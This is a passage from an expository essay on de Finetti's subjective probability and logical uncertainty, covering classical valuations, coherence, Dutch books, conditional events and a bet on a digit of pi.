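# Probabilistic and Logical Uncertainty: De Finetti and the Classical Valuation

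## Events, valuations and two kinds of uncertainty

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth or falsity follows from what a person accepts, so that more reasoning or computation could remove it. For example, someone may accept the axioms of arithmetic but doubt a conjecture that follows from them, or know what π is but not know its millionth digit. Philosophers contrast this with empirical uncertainty, which more observation would remove. Probability theory was first applied to coins, dice and other empirical matters, and philosophers and logicians dispute whether it also fits logical uncertainty. Much of the dispute concerns the account of uncertainty given by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who explained a person's probability for a statement as the price at which that person would bet on it.

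A friend tosses a coin, peeks at it and covers it with his hand. He then sells a ticket that pays one euro if the coin shows heads and nothing otherwise. A second ticket pays one euro if the quadrillionth decimal digit of π is odd and nothing otherwise. A bettor with no special information about the coin or the digit might well pay fifty cents for each ticket.

Both facts are already settled, since the coin has landed and the digit of π was never open. In *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, published in Scientific American, the statistician David Spiegelhalter uses the covered coin to argue that once it has landed no randomness remains, only the ignorance of the person who has not looked. He reports that most people hesitate and then say "50–50" again. The example is old, and Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, credit the mathematician Émile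 Borel with observing that it makes perfect sense to be uncertain about a toss that is already over.

The two bets differ in how the bettor could find out the answer. Thinking won't tell her how the coin landed, because somebody has to lift the hand covering it. But she can work out the digit of π, since it follows from the definition of π and the rules of arithmetic, both of which she knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes the same distinction between a coin toss we haven't seen and the parity of the 87,653rd digit of π, where reasoning in isolation can and should change our beliefs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs.

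In practice, the bettor would struggle to compute the quadrillionth digit of π. Yee reports in *y-cruncher*, a page about his program for computing mathematical constants, that the record for π is 314 trillion digits, which took 110 days on a 384-core server. The quadrillionth digit is more than three times as far out. The bettor might also learn it by asking someone with a larger machine, and the answer would then be an observation. Her uncertainty is still logical, because in principle she could work out the digit without being told. In practice the two kinds of uncertainty are usually mixed. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer that runs a known program. One may be unsure of its output because one has not seen the input, or because one has not had time to work out what the program does with it.

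### Sentences and valuations

De Finetti used the word "event" for a single statement, either true or false, about which someone may be uncertain. Logicians represent events by sentences of a formal language. The language has propositional variables, which are letters standing for simple statements, and builds further sentences from them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). Two variables are enough here, H for "the covered coin shows heads" and O for "the quadrillionth decimal digit of π is odd". ¬O and H ∧ ¬O are then sentences, as are infinitely many other combinations.

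A classical valuation is a function v that gives every sentence the value 1 (true) or 0 (false) and obeys the truth tables. For any sentences θ and φ:

- v(¬θ) = 1 − v(θ)
- v(θ ∧ φ) = the smaller of v(θ) and v(φ)
- v(θ ∨ φ) = the larger of v(θ) and v(φ)

Once the variables have values under v, these rules determine the value of every other sentence. Logicians call this compositionality. A language with two variables, H and O, therefore has four valuations, one for each way of marking them true or false.

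A sentence φ is a logical consequence of θ, or θ implies φ, if every valuation that gives θ the value 1 also gives φ the value 1. A tautology, such as O ∨ ¬O, is a sentence that has the value 1 under every valuation.

Suppose the bettor thinks the coin is slightly bent and favours heads, but has no view about the digit. She can spread a total weight of 1 over the four valuations. The probability of a sentence is then the weighted average of its truth values under the four valuations.

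| Valuation | Weight | H | O | H ∧ O | H ∨ O | O ∨ ¬O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v₂ | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v₃ | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v₄ | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |

For example, the entry for H ∨ O is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8. In general, the probability of a sentence S is the sum of c(w) × |S|w over all possibilities w, where c(w) is the weight on w and |S|w is the truth value of S at w. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, calls this weighted average a convex combination of truth values, meaning that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

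Averaging does not preserve compositionality, since the probabilities of two sentences do not in general determine the probability of their conjunction. In the table, O and ¬O both have probability 0.5. O ∧ O is equivalent to O, so it also has probability 0.5, but O ∧ ¬O has probability 0. Hosni and Landes use an argument of this form to distinguish degrees of belief from degrees of truth, because some logics do compute a sentence's degree of truth from those of its parts.

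### The axioms and what follows from them

One can also define probability without mentioning weights. Baldi and Hosni (2022), in *A Logic-Based Tractable Approximation of Probability*, give two conditions on a function P that assigns every sentence a number between 0 and 1:

1. If θ is a theorem, then P(θ) = 1.
2. If θ and φ are incompatible, meaning that ¬(θ ∧ φ) is a theorem, then P(θ ∨ φ) = P(θ) + P(φ).

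A theorem is a sentence provable in classical logic. In a propositional language, the theorems are exactly the tautologies. A probability function is any function that meets both conditions.

The sentence θ ∨ ¬θ is a theorem, so its probability is 1. Because θ and ¬θ are incompatible, this probability also equals P(θ) + P(¬θ). Hence P(¬θ) = 1 − P(θ). Baldi and Hosni find this unwelcome because a person with no information about θ cannot give low support to both θ and its negation.

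Now suppose that θ implies φ. No valuation makes θ true and φ false, so θ and ¬φ are incompatible, and the second axiom gives P(θ ∨ ¬φ) = P(θ) + P(¬φ). By the result about negation, P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ), so the sum is P(θ) + 1 − P(φ). This sum is a probability, so it is at most 1, and therefore P(θ) ≤ P(φ). So a person whose probabilities obey the axioms is never more confident of a sentence than of anything it implies.

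Monotonicity, the last result, also helps show that the functions obeying the axioms are exactly the weighted averages. It is easy to check that every weighted average obeys the axioms. Conversely, given any P that obeys them, let the weights be its values for the four complete descriptions H ∧ O, H ∧ ¬O, ¬H ∧ O and ¬H ∧ ¬O. These exclude one another and exhaust the cases, so the weights sum to 1. Any sentence that is not a contradiction is equivalent to the disjunction of the descriptions that make it true. Equivalent sentences imply each other, so by monotonicity they have equal probability, and the probability of the sentence is the sum of the corresponding weights. A contradiction gets 0 under both P and the weighted average. Bradley's *Nonclassical Probability and Convex Hulls* (2017) states the general result that the probability functions are exactly the convex combinations of classical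 truth-value functions.

Monotonicity is easy to satisfy in the table, where anyone can see that H ∧ O implies H, but much harder to satisfy when the implication is difficult to find. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then within arithmetic "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, as it implies every arithmetical truth. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must then be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. They trace recognition of this problem at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

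The axioms require a person to be certain of every logical truth and never more confident in a claim than in its consequences. Philosophers call this condition logical omniscience. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, challenges it with the case of a first-year logic student who has just learned truth tables and has to work out whether Peirce's Law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is a tautology. Here p → q abbreviates ¬p ∨ q. In the two rows of the table where p is true, the whole formula is true because its consequent is p. In the two rows where p is false, p → q is true, so (p → q) → p is false and the whole formula is again true. Peirce's Law is therefore a tautology, but a student who has filled in only two rows does not know that yet. Pettigrew thinks it is clear that she is not irrational if she is less than certain, or if she grows more certain with each row.

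If she is 80 per cent confident in the formula after two rows, no choice of weights can represent her confidence. The weights would have to put a total of 0.2 on valuations that make the formula false, but all four give it the value 1, so every weighted average of them is also 1.

### How a valuation resolves uncertainty

Hosni and Landes speak of valuations as resolving uncertainty, which has a definite meaning in terms of betting. Suppose a bettor holds tickets on H, on O, on H ∨ O and on a hundred more complicated sentences. If she learns that v₂ is the correct valuation, she can settle all of them at once. The tickets on H and H ∨ O pay, for example, and the ticket on O does not. De Finetti's condition of coherence, on which no combination of bets may lose money under every admitted valuation, assumes that a valuation settles bets in this way.

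Three properties of a classical valuation make this work. It is total, so every sentence gets a value and every ticket is settled. It is two-valued, so a ticket pays in full or not at all. It also respects the connectives, so if the ticket on O pays, the ticket on ¬O does not. A function can have any two of these properties without the third, which the summary "every statement is true or false" obscures. Alternatives to the classical picture differ in which properties they drop.

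If nobody has told the bettor about the digit, a function may assign no value to O. Such a function is not total, even if every value it does assign is 1 or 0 and fits the truth tables. Baldi and Hosni work with partial assignments of this sort. If O instead receives the value ½, the function is no longer two-valued. The rules given above for "not", "and" and "or" still apply, and they give both ¬O and O ∨ ¬O the value ½, so a ticket on O ∨ ¬O, a classical tautology, no longer pays in full. Some many-valued logics have exactly these rules, and under them a ticket pays in proportion to the formula's degree of truth.

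The condition on the connectives is perhaps the easiest to overlook. A function may give every sentence a 1 or 0 and still mark O and ¬O both true, or both false. Hosni and Landes describe a betting scheme due to the economist Jaffray in which a ticket on a sentence pays only if the information received implies that sentence. If no information about the digit has been received, the tickets on O and on ¬O both pay nothing, while the ticket on O ∨ ¬O pays in full. Every payout is still 0 or 1, but the truth tables for "not" and "or" both fail. Pettigrew also keeps a definite truth value for everything the person has a degree of belief in, but drops the guarantee that those values respect logic.

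### Which valuations are left?

The four rows of the table treated the coin and the digit alike, which is right for the coin but not for the digit. Nothing the bettor accepts excludes either the rows where H is true or the rows where it is false. But if the digit is odd, arithmetic excludes v₂ and v₄, so all the weight belongs on v₁ and v₃, and P(O) must be 1. If the digit is even, P(O) must be 0. A price of fifty cents is wrong in either case, and the bettor cannot tell whether it is too high or too low.

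The truth tables alone do not exclude those rows, however, because O is a bare letter in a propositional language and v₂ is as good a valuation as v₁. The problem arises when "theorem" in the first axiom covers the theorems of arithmetic as well as the tautologies. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, consider probabilities that give 1 to everything provable in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Those axioms prove the output of every computation that halts, so no uncertainty remains about any such output, including the parity of a digit of π. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine a framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir in which every admitted interpretation of the language gives the arithmetical symbols their standard meaning. Every arithmetical truth then has probability 1, including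 truths that the Peano axioms cannot prove, and uncertainty is possible only in the empirical part of the language.

Treating O as a bare letter lets the bettor keep her 50 per cent, but the model then represents the digit exactly as it represents the coin, and nothing in it explains why thinking should help with one and not the other. Adding arithmetic to the model distinguishes the two but removes the uncertainty about the digit. When logic or mathematics fixes whether a statement is true, is there more than one valuation to be uncertain between, and if so, what makes the others possible?

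## What de Finetti said about determinism and the digits of π

In the preface to the 1974 edition of his main book, *Theory of Probability*, de Finetti wrote that a person can be uncertain about the digits of π. Logicians also cite the book for the assumption that the facts people are uncertain about are "deterministic". Baldi and Hosni, for example, cite it when they describe the classical picture, in which a total valuation resolves all uncertainty. They write that in probabilistic modelling this amounts to the usual assumption about the "deterministic nature" of the phenomena. The citation looks odd, because de Finetti rejected determinism in 1931 and still found it incomprehensible in the 1970s.

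The trouble lies in the word "deterministic", which can stand for three claims:

- Bivalence: every event is either true or false.
- Causal determinism: earlier states of the world, together with its laws, fix all later ones.
- Computability: a person could work out the answer by following a known procedure.

One can accept some of these claims without accepting the others. If nature is partly random, a coin tossed tomorrow will still either land heads or not, even though nothing today determines which. Each digit of π is odd or even, and a computer can calculate which, but no earlier state of the world causes it to be so.

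De Finetti required events to be bivalent. He rejected causal determinism when he was young and later treated it as irrelevant. He also held that whether a statement can have a probability does not depend on computability.

### What counts as an event

Bivalence fits awkwardly with the rest of de Finetti's early philosophy. In *Probabilism*, first published in Italian in 1931, de Finetti (1989) attacked the idea of absolute truth. He still wanted to use the words "true" and "false", so he adopted the convention that a proposition is objective if a person always knows in which circumstances she must call it true and in which false. Reports of observable facts qualify, and so do propositions that a proof can settle. A proposition about the parity of a digit of π is therefore objective in the same sense as one about the fall of a coin.

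The convention also excludes some statements. "The probability of heads is ½" is not an event, because it expresses somebody's state of mind and no fact could make it true or false. De Finetti took another example from mathematics, the infinite series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. Its running totals alternate between 1 and 0, so it has no sum in the ordinary sense. Cesàro proposed a definition that averages the running totals instead, which gives a sum of ½. Asking whether the sum is really ½ is meaningless until someone chooses a definition.

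De Finetti used the series again in *La prévision*, his Paris lectures of 1937. He says there that a notion is a mere word until one knows how to verify statements that contain it, in a passage the philosopher Suppes quotes in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*. In *Theory of Probability*, de Finetti put this requirement in terms of bets, saying that an unknown quantity must be specified well enough that people who have bet on it could not end up disagreeing about its value.

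So de Finetti requires bivalence only of statements whose probability he discusses. Somebody must first specify what would make such a statement true and what would make it false. De Finetti does not assert that every possible statement is already true or false.

Scholars disagree about how much this excludes. In *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, Berkovitz argues that de Finetti gave probabilities only to events that someone could verify, that almost all commentators have missed this, and that the resulting theory is in effect non-classical. If Berkovitz is right, de Finetti's events need not include every sentence of a language, because some sentences may not be verifiable. A classical valuation, however, gives every sentence a truth value. De Finetti's work would then support the claim that each event has one of two values more strongly than it supports a valuation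 that covers every sentence. A later section discusses bets that nobody can ever settle.

### Bets that lapse

De Finetti also worked out a logic with three truth values, which looks like a clear departure from bivalence. In a course at Trieste in 1932, he discussed a bet on a football match in which a draw voids the bet. The bettor is backing the conditional statement that if one of the teams wins, it will be team A. This statement is true if A wins, false if the other team wins, and neither if the match is drawn, in which case the bettor gets her money back.

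De Finetti presented the theory at a congress in Paris in 1935, and most scholars date it to that year. Baratgin (2021), in *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, found nearly all of it in a typescript that de Finetti dated 16 September 1928. The typescript's example is a bet that a coin will show heads if somebody throws it. If nobody throws it, logicians count the ordinary implication "thrown implies heads" as true because its first part is false, but the bettor can't reasonably claim her winnings.

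| Coin thrown | Heads | "Thrown implies heads" | Bet on heads if thrown |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | won |
| true | false | false | lost |
| false | true or false | true | void |

De Finetti at first called the third value "insignificant" and later "indeterminate". He did not consider it an alternative to true and false. According to Baratgin, he laid the three-valued logic over the ordinary two-valued one and defined two operations, "thesis" and "hypothesis", that lead from the three values back to two. The table shows how this is possible, since two ordinary events, that someone throws the coin and that it shows heads, determine the outcome of the bet. De Finetti also allowed conditional events whose parts are themselves conditional, but ordinary events still determine whether such a bet wins, loses or lapses.

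We can check this with prices, because a bettor can build a conditional ticket from ordinary ones. Suppose she pays 45 cents for a ticket worth one euro if team A wins, and prices a similar ticket on a draw at 25 cents. She buys the first ticket and six tenths of the second, which costs her 45 + 15 = 60 cents. If A wins she collects one euro, if the other team wins she collects nothing, and after a draw she gets her 60 cents back. A conditional ticket priced at 60 cents has exactly the same payments. If she priced it differently, someone could make a certain profit by buying whichever of the two was cheaper from her and selling her the other.

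In general, let E₂ be the condition and E₁ the event that she bets on if E₂ holds, and let p be the price of the conditional ticket. The same construction costs P(E₁ ∧ E₂) for the first ticket and p × (1 − P(E₂)) for the share of the second. The total has to equal p:

P(E₁ ∧ E₂) + p × (1 − P(E₂)) = p

Hence p = P(E₁ ∧ E₂) / P(E₂), the usual formula for the probability of E₁ given E₂. In the football example, p = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6. De Finetti derived the formula differently in *La prévision*, by writing the bettor's gain in each of the three outcomes as a linear equation. Unless the determinant of this system is zero, someone can choose the stakes so that she loses in every outcome. Setting the determinant to zero gives the formula.

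In de Finetti's logic of conditional events, the third value means that a bet is void, not that its outcome is unknown. A bet on a digit of π that nobody has computed is either won or lost, even though the bettor does not know which. De Finetti's conditional events therefore do not help with logical uncertainty.

### Causes and gases

De Finetti wrote near the beginning of *Probabilism* that "we cannot accept determinism." He thought it was meaningless rather than false. In his view, facts need no causes, and people imagine causal relations because they find them convenient for explaining and predicting. When he denied that eclipses cause wars, for instance, he meant that an eclipse tomorrow would not make him expect a war any more than he already did, whereas a superstitious person would expect one. He could find no reason, in logic or in the facts, for preferring his own attitude, except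 that it was his. On this account the idea of a cause depends on the idea of probability, so probability can't rest on a thesis about causes.

De Finetti was equally impatient with people who think that an event has a probability only while it is undecided. He wrote that they put nature in the position of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay because it has no reason to choose either. He answered them by quoting Borel's remark about the coin that has already landed. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand had argued that rain tomorrow has no objective probability because physical forces already fix whether it will rain. De Finetti agreed that it has none, but he thought objective probability was nonsense whether or not physical forces determine events.

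Near the end of the essay, de Finetti imagines a reader who accepts his view of probability but remains a determinist about the world. He answers that what would be left of determinism is "Little. Perhaps nothing." As evidence he cites Boyle's law, that at a given temperature the volume of a gas is inversely proportional to its pressure, which had once looked like a strict law of nature. In the kinetic theory of gases it is only overwhelmingly probable, because it results from the disordered motion of huge numbers of molecules. De Finetti admits that this does not refute determinism, since the physicists who hold the theory suppose that each molecule follows an exact path. He only claims that more and more laws have turned out to be probabilistic, as Boyle's did, and that nothing guarantees the rest will not.

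De Finetti is more accommodating in the endnotes to *Probabilism* than in the text. In one, he says he could concede, for the sake of argument, that strict and unchanging causal relations are objective, in which case his criticism would apply only to causes that have some influence without being decisive. In another, he says a reader can accept his account of probability without accepting his views on empirical reality. So even in 1931, when he was most hostile to determinism, his account of probability did not depend on rejecting it.

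De Finetti's late work shows the same combination of dislike for determinism and indifference to it. Suppes quotes a passage from the second volume of *Theory of Probability* in which de Finetti calls the attachment to determinism incomprehensible and says he discussed the subject only to decide that it was not relevant. A page later, de Finetti calls the search for hidden deterministic causes behind quantum physics distasteful. In a 1976 text, he describes the choice between determinism and indeterminism as undecidable and illusory, and says scientists may use whichever kind of theory seems more useful for the phenomena at hand.

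Suppes supports this last attitude with a theorem that Donald Ornstein and Benjamin Weiss published in 1991, after de Finetti's death. It applies, for example, to an idealised billiard ball that loses no energy as it bounces off the sides of a table and a rounded obstacle in the middle. The ball obeys the deterministic laws of mechanics, but its path is chaotic. Ornstein and Weiss construct a rival model in which the ball stays in one region of the table for a set time and then jumps to one of two points, depending on the toss of a biased coin. If every measurement has at least some minimum error, however small, nobody can tell the two models apart, no matter how many observations they make. Suppes thinks that de Finetti would have been pleased. The theorem covers only certain chaotic systems, though Suppes expects similar results for many others.

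Baldi and Hosni's citation is therefore correct only in the sense that de Finetti assumed every event turns out true or false. This is presumably what they mean, since their sentence is about valuations. De Finetti never assumed that anything causes events to turn out as they do, and he would probably have disliked having his name linked to determinism.

### The argument about computable facts

De Finetti says in the opening of the 1974 preface that probabilistic reasoning arises simply from our being uncertain about something. We may be uncertain about the future, about a past that nobody noticed or that somebody has half forgotten, or about something we could know by computation or logical deduction if we were willing and able to make the effort. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers reprints the opening with comments in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*.

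According to de Finetti, a physicist working on the theory of gases has the same probabilities whether she takes the underlying process to be random or strictly deterministic. Similarly, he writes that it makes no difference to someone forecasting the digits in a table whether they are random or are the 2001st to 3000th decimal digits of π.

One can read the second example in two ways. The forecaster may not know where the table comes from. She is then uncertain about what somebody printed, which is an ordinary matter of fact, and few people would object to her using probabilities. Or she may know that the digits belong to π but not have worked them out. De Finetti must mean to include this case too, because he has just mentioned computations that one does not bother to make, and he then remarks that the digits are "in principle, computable by you".

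On that second reading, the gas is not a very good parallel. A forecaster who learns that her table comes from π can look up the digits, but a physicist who becomes convinced that the molecules follow exact paths cannot use that information, because she cannot measure the paths. De Finetti can still fairly claim that the forecaster's odds need not change until she looks up the digits.

In *Concerning Certainty and Uncertainty*, the second chapter of the book, de Finetti arrives at the same point from determinism. Even if determinism were true in its most absolute form, people would still be uncertain about the future, because they do not know the present state of the world or all of its laws. If they knew these too, they still could not calculate everything to come, as Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect, could. This remaining uncertainty is logical. He then extends his list to tautology,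 meaning whatever is true or false by definition alone.

His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A probability expresses the uncertainty of a particular person and nothing else.
2. It does not matter where the uncertainty comes from.
3. People are often uncertain about facts that they could compute or deduce.
4. Therefore such facts can have probabilities between 0 and 1.

Premise 3 is hard to deny. De Finetti held premise 1 all his life. In 1931 he wrote that probability exists for him only as a function of his degree of ignorance. He repeated the point in a 1979 lecture course in Rome, where he said that it is senseless to speak of an event's probability except in relation to what a given person knows (Williamson 2009, *Review of Bruno de Finetti's 'Philosophical Lectures on Probability'*).

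The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys would have rejected premise 1. In a book also called *Theory of Probability*, he considered the 10,000th digit of *e*, the base of natural logarithms. Nobody knew the digit, but Jeffreys denied that the probability of a 5 was therefore 0.1. The rules of pure mathematics entail either that the digit is a 5 or that it is not, so a 5 is either certain or impossible given those rules. For Jeffreys, the data determine the probability whether or not anyone has worked out what follows from them.

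Wagenmakers, who has run Bayesian tests on the digits of π, sides with de Finetti in a post on Bayesian Spectacles. He expects that George Pólya, a mathematician who wrote at length about plausible reasoning in mathematics, would have agreed. Wagenmakers asks why Jeffreys, if he insists on the data of pure mathematics for a digit of *e*, does not insist on the data of pure physics for a coin toss. Jeffreys can reply that the definition of *e* is enough to settle its digits, while the laws of physics settle how a coin lands only when combined with its initial speed and spin, which the bettor has not measured.

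Wagenmakers's other, harder question is whether Jeffreys would also refuse to assign an intermediate probability to an unproved conjecture, such as that all ten digits occur equally often in *e*. If the rules of mathematics entail or contradict the conjecture, Jeffreys's principle requires him to refuse. But then nobody could call such a conjecture likely, or better supported than another, which seems a serious drawback of the principle.

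A different worry about Premise 2 is that the source of an uncertainty does seem to matter, because it affects what would remove it. De Finetti had already dealt with a similar difficulty in *Probabilism*. One urn holds equal numbers of white and black balls. A second holds twice as many of one colour as of the other, but nobody knows which colour is in the majority. The probability of drawing white is ½ for both, but the first ½ seems better founded. De Finetti replied that the two opinions are the same and differ only in what he called their stability. A few draws, or a glance inside, could change the opinion about the second urn but not about the first.

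The coin under the friend's hand and the quadrillionth digit of π could differ in a similar way. Both tickets cost fifty cents now, but lifting the hand would change the price of one, and a long calculation would change the price of the other. This seems to me the best defence of premise 2, but it has a gap. De Finetti explains stability by how an opinion would respond to learning that other events had occurred. For π, these events are the intermediate results of the calculation, which are also mathematical truths, and the bettor needs to be uncertain about them too.

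### Possible for whom?

The argument leaves open which cases the bettor may treat as possible. De Finetti treated that question separately from probability. In *Prevision and Probability*, the third chapter of his book, he distinguishes the logic of certainty, which is ordinary logic, from the logic of uncertainty. In ordinary logic, a statement either follows from the given premises, is ruled out by them, or remains possible. A person's probabilities then concern only the statements that remain possible.

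When the premises are what a person knows, possibility is relative to that person. If the friend who peeked at the coin saw heads, tails is no longer possible for him, though it still is for the bettor. But possibility in this sense depends only on a person's information and presupposes logical omniscience, so only one parity of the quadrillionth digit of π is possible for either of them.

The early texts favour this strict notion. In *Probabilism*, de Finetti compares the logical relations between events to the shape of an object, and a person's opinion to the view of it from a point she is free to choose. Her choice doesn't change the shape. His example is a numerologist who gives the number 7 a probability of 9/10 of coming up in a lottery draw, and the number 39 a probability of 8/10. De Finetti calls the man crazy but not inconsistent, provided that he gives a probability of at least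 7/10 to both numbers coming up. The probability that at least one doesn't come up is at most 1/10 + 2/10 = 3/10, so he would contradict himself if he gave both coming up a probability of 6/10.

In the essay, de Finetti also describes mathematical truths as "pure tautologies", and says that formal logic helps us avoid contradiction by showing when we have expressed the same opinion in different forms. On this view, which is very close to Jeffreys's view of *e*, all arithmetical truths would be one opinion in many forms, and a person who is certain of some and half-confident of others would have contradicted herself, though she may not know it.

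The 1974 preface requires a broader notion of possibility, on which both parities are possible for a person who has not done the calculation. What is possible for her would then depend on what she has worked out as well as on what she has been told. De Finetti may have changed his mind, and Berkovitz points out that some tension is to be expected in writings that span six decades. But the logic of certainty, as de Finetti describes it, does not allow for this notion, because it sorts statements by what follows from the premises, regardless of what anyone has derived.

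The price of the ticket depends on which notion is used. Under the strict one, the ticket on the digit pays either in every possible case or in none, so someone who offers to buy or sell it at fifty cents has agreed to a certain loss of fifty cents.

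## The betting argument and the valuation that settles the bets

Whether the loss on the digit is certain depends on which outcomes count as possible, and de Finetti's definition of coherence does not specify them. In a second paper of 1931, on the subjective meaning of probability, he considers a person who has put prices on several events. She is coherent if no competitor can choose bets on those events that gain him money *in ogni caso*, in every case. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates*, translates the definition and proves de Finetti's main theorem, that prices are coherent exactly when they obey the rules of probability, but the proof requires a list of the possible cases.

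### Prices, stakes and payments

The bettor publishes a price for each sentence on some list and must buy or sell at that price. Suppose she prices the sentence H, "the covered coin shows heads," at 0.60 euros. Her opponent can put a stake of 3 on H, so he pays her 1.80 euros and receives 3 euros if the coin shows heads. He can also choose a stake of −3, in which case she pays him 1.80 euros and receives 3 euros if the coin shows heads. Since she does not know whether he will choose a positive or negative stake, she has a reason not to set the price too high or too low.

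Let the sentences be θ₁, …, θₙ, her prices a₁, …, aₙ and his stakes s₁, …, sₙ. If the valuation v settles the bets, her balance is

s₁(a₁ − v(θ₁)) + … + sₙ(aₙ − v(θₙ))

Her prices are coherent if no choice of stakes makes this balance negative under every admitted valuation. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees such a loss a Dutch book.

Suppose she prices p at 0.60 and ¬p at 0.50. Her opponent sells her one ticket on each, so both stakes are −1. She pays 1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out whether p is true or false, so she gets 1 back and loses 0.10.

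De Finetti's theorem is that a list of prices is coherent if and only if some probability function gives each sentence its price. He concluded that the classical rules of probability all follow from coherence. Economists call a riskless profit like the opponent's an arbitrage. Maggis (2023) argues in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti’s early contributions* that the 1931 paper laid the foundations of modern arbitrage theory.

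Coherence usually leaves the bettor a wide range of prices to choose from. If she prices H at 0.60 and O, that the quadrillionth digit of π is odd, at 0.50, she can price H ∧ O anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50. De Finetti proved that the coherent prices for a further event always form an interval, and he called this result the fundamental theorem of probability. The interval can be a single point, as it is for tautologies.

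### Why the theorem holds

The proof is easiest to see geometrically. A list of n prices is a point in n-dimensional space, and so is each valuation, where each coordinate is 1 or 0. For p and ¬p, the valuations are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their weighted averages form the segment between them, where the two coordinates sum to 1. The prices (0.60, 0.50) sum to 1.10, so they lie just off the segment.

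First suppose that the bettor's prices are a weighted average of valuations. We can average her balance over these valuations using the same weights. The average payment on each ticket equals its price, so her average balance is zero whatever the stakes. If she lost under every valuation, this average would be negative, so there is no Dutch book against her. Mundici credits both halves of the theorem to de Finetti, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits this half to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955.

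Now suppose that her prices form a point a outside the set of weighted averages. Let b be the point of that set nearest to a. A plane halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them, has a on one side and every valuation on the other. The direction of that line gives the opponent his stakes, b − a. Under any valuation v, the bettor's balance is then

(b − a) · (a − v) = −|b − a|² − (b − a) · (v − b)

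where the dot means "multiply matching coordinates and add". The last product is never negative. If it were negative for some v, a point a little way along from b towards v would be nearer to a than b is. So she loses at least the squared distance between a and b, whatever happens.

With the prices 0.60 and 0.50, the nearest point is (0.55, 0.45), so the stake on each ticket is −0.05. Multiplying by 20 makes each stake −1, which means selling one ticket on p and one on ¬p.

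The same method shows why a coherent bettor never prices a sentence above something it implies. Suppose she prices H at 0.40 and H ∧ O at 0.50. The valuations give the points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), the last of them twice, and her prices lie outside the triangle these points form. Her opponent buys H from her and sells her H ∧ O, so she is down 0.10 euros before the bets are settled. If H ∧ O is true, the payments on the two tickets cancel. If H is true and O is false, she loses another euro. If H is false, neither ticket pays.

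Steeger (2018) points out in *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* that de Finetti himself described coherence this way in *Theory of Probability*. In that book, de Finetti also chose to ignore sure losses that can be made as small as one likes. This makes no difference for a finite list of true-or-false events, where the squared distance sets a minimum loss.

### Peirce's Law, π and the World Cup

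The logic student who has filled in half of her truth table sells a ticket on Peirce's Law at 0.80. The ticket pays 1 under all four valuations of p and q, so she loses 0.20 under each. Because she is pricing only one sentence, the space is a line, and all four valuations are at the point 1. *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (2014) contains the general result that a single ticket makes a Dutch book against anyone who prices a tautology below 1, however many variables the tautology contains.

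By contrast, the ticket on O at 0.50 carries no sure loss if O is an unanalysed variable. There are then two valuations, one giving O the value 0 and the other giving it 1. The buyer loses 0.50 under the first and gains 0.50 under the second. Any other price between 0 and 1 would also avoid a sure loss.

If only valuations that obey arithmetic count, one of the two is excluded, and at 0.50 the bettor is certain to lose to an opponent who trades in the right direction. Only the list of valuations has changed, not her price, her evidence or the terms of the ticket.

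Changing the list of valuations is routine in ordinary applications. Mundici considers the sentence "Brazil will win the next World Cup" and the matching sentences for Spain and France. Propositional logic allows eight valuations of the three sentences, but at most one team can win, so he removes the four in which two or three teams win. Suppose that a bettor prices each sentence at 0.40. Her prices are coherent if all eight valuations count. If only the remaining four count, her opponent can sell her all three tickets for 1.20, and she will get back at most 1. The fact that propositional logic allows two winners does not make her prices reasonable.

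Removing a valuation for π follows the same rule, except that the bettor does not know which one to remove. A price of 0 or 1 is not safe either. Suppose she posts 1 and her opponent sells her the ticket. She breaks even if the digit is odd and loses a euro if it is even. *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* calls a bet that can lose but never win a weak Dutch book. So a price for O strictly between 0 and 1 exposes her to a certain loss if the list contains only the valuation that is arithmetically correct, and a price of 0 or 1 exposes her to a weak Dutch book if both valuations count.

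### Do prices express belief?

De Finetti wanted to draw a conclusion about belief from a theorem about prices. To do so, he had to assume that prices express what the bettor believes, that a total valuation settles every bet, and that the admitted valuations are fixed before the betting starts. Critics have attacked all three assumptions.

Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who gave a similar argument in 1926, noticed that people may have a "reluctance to bother with trifles", and large stakes frighten them for other reasons. A person may also want each of two bets separately but not both together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus. She might risk two dollars on either of two bets but refuse to take both, because she might then have to walk home. Arguments for adding probabilities assume that she values the bets together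 at the sum of their separate values. One possible reply is to measure the payments in utility, which is how much the person wants each outcome, but a bookmaker cannot pay her in utility.

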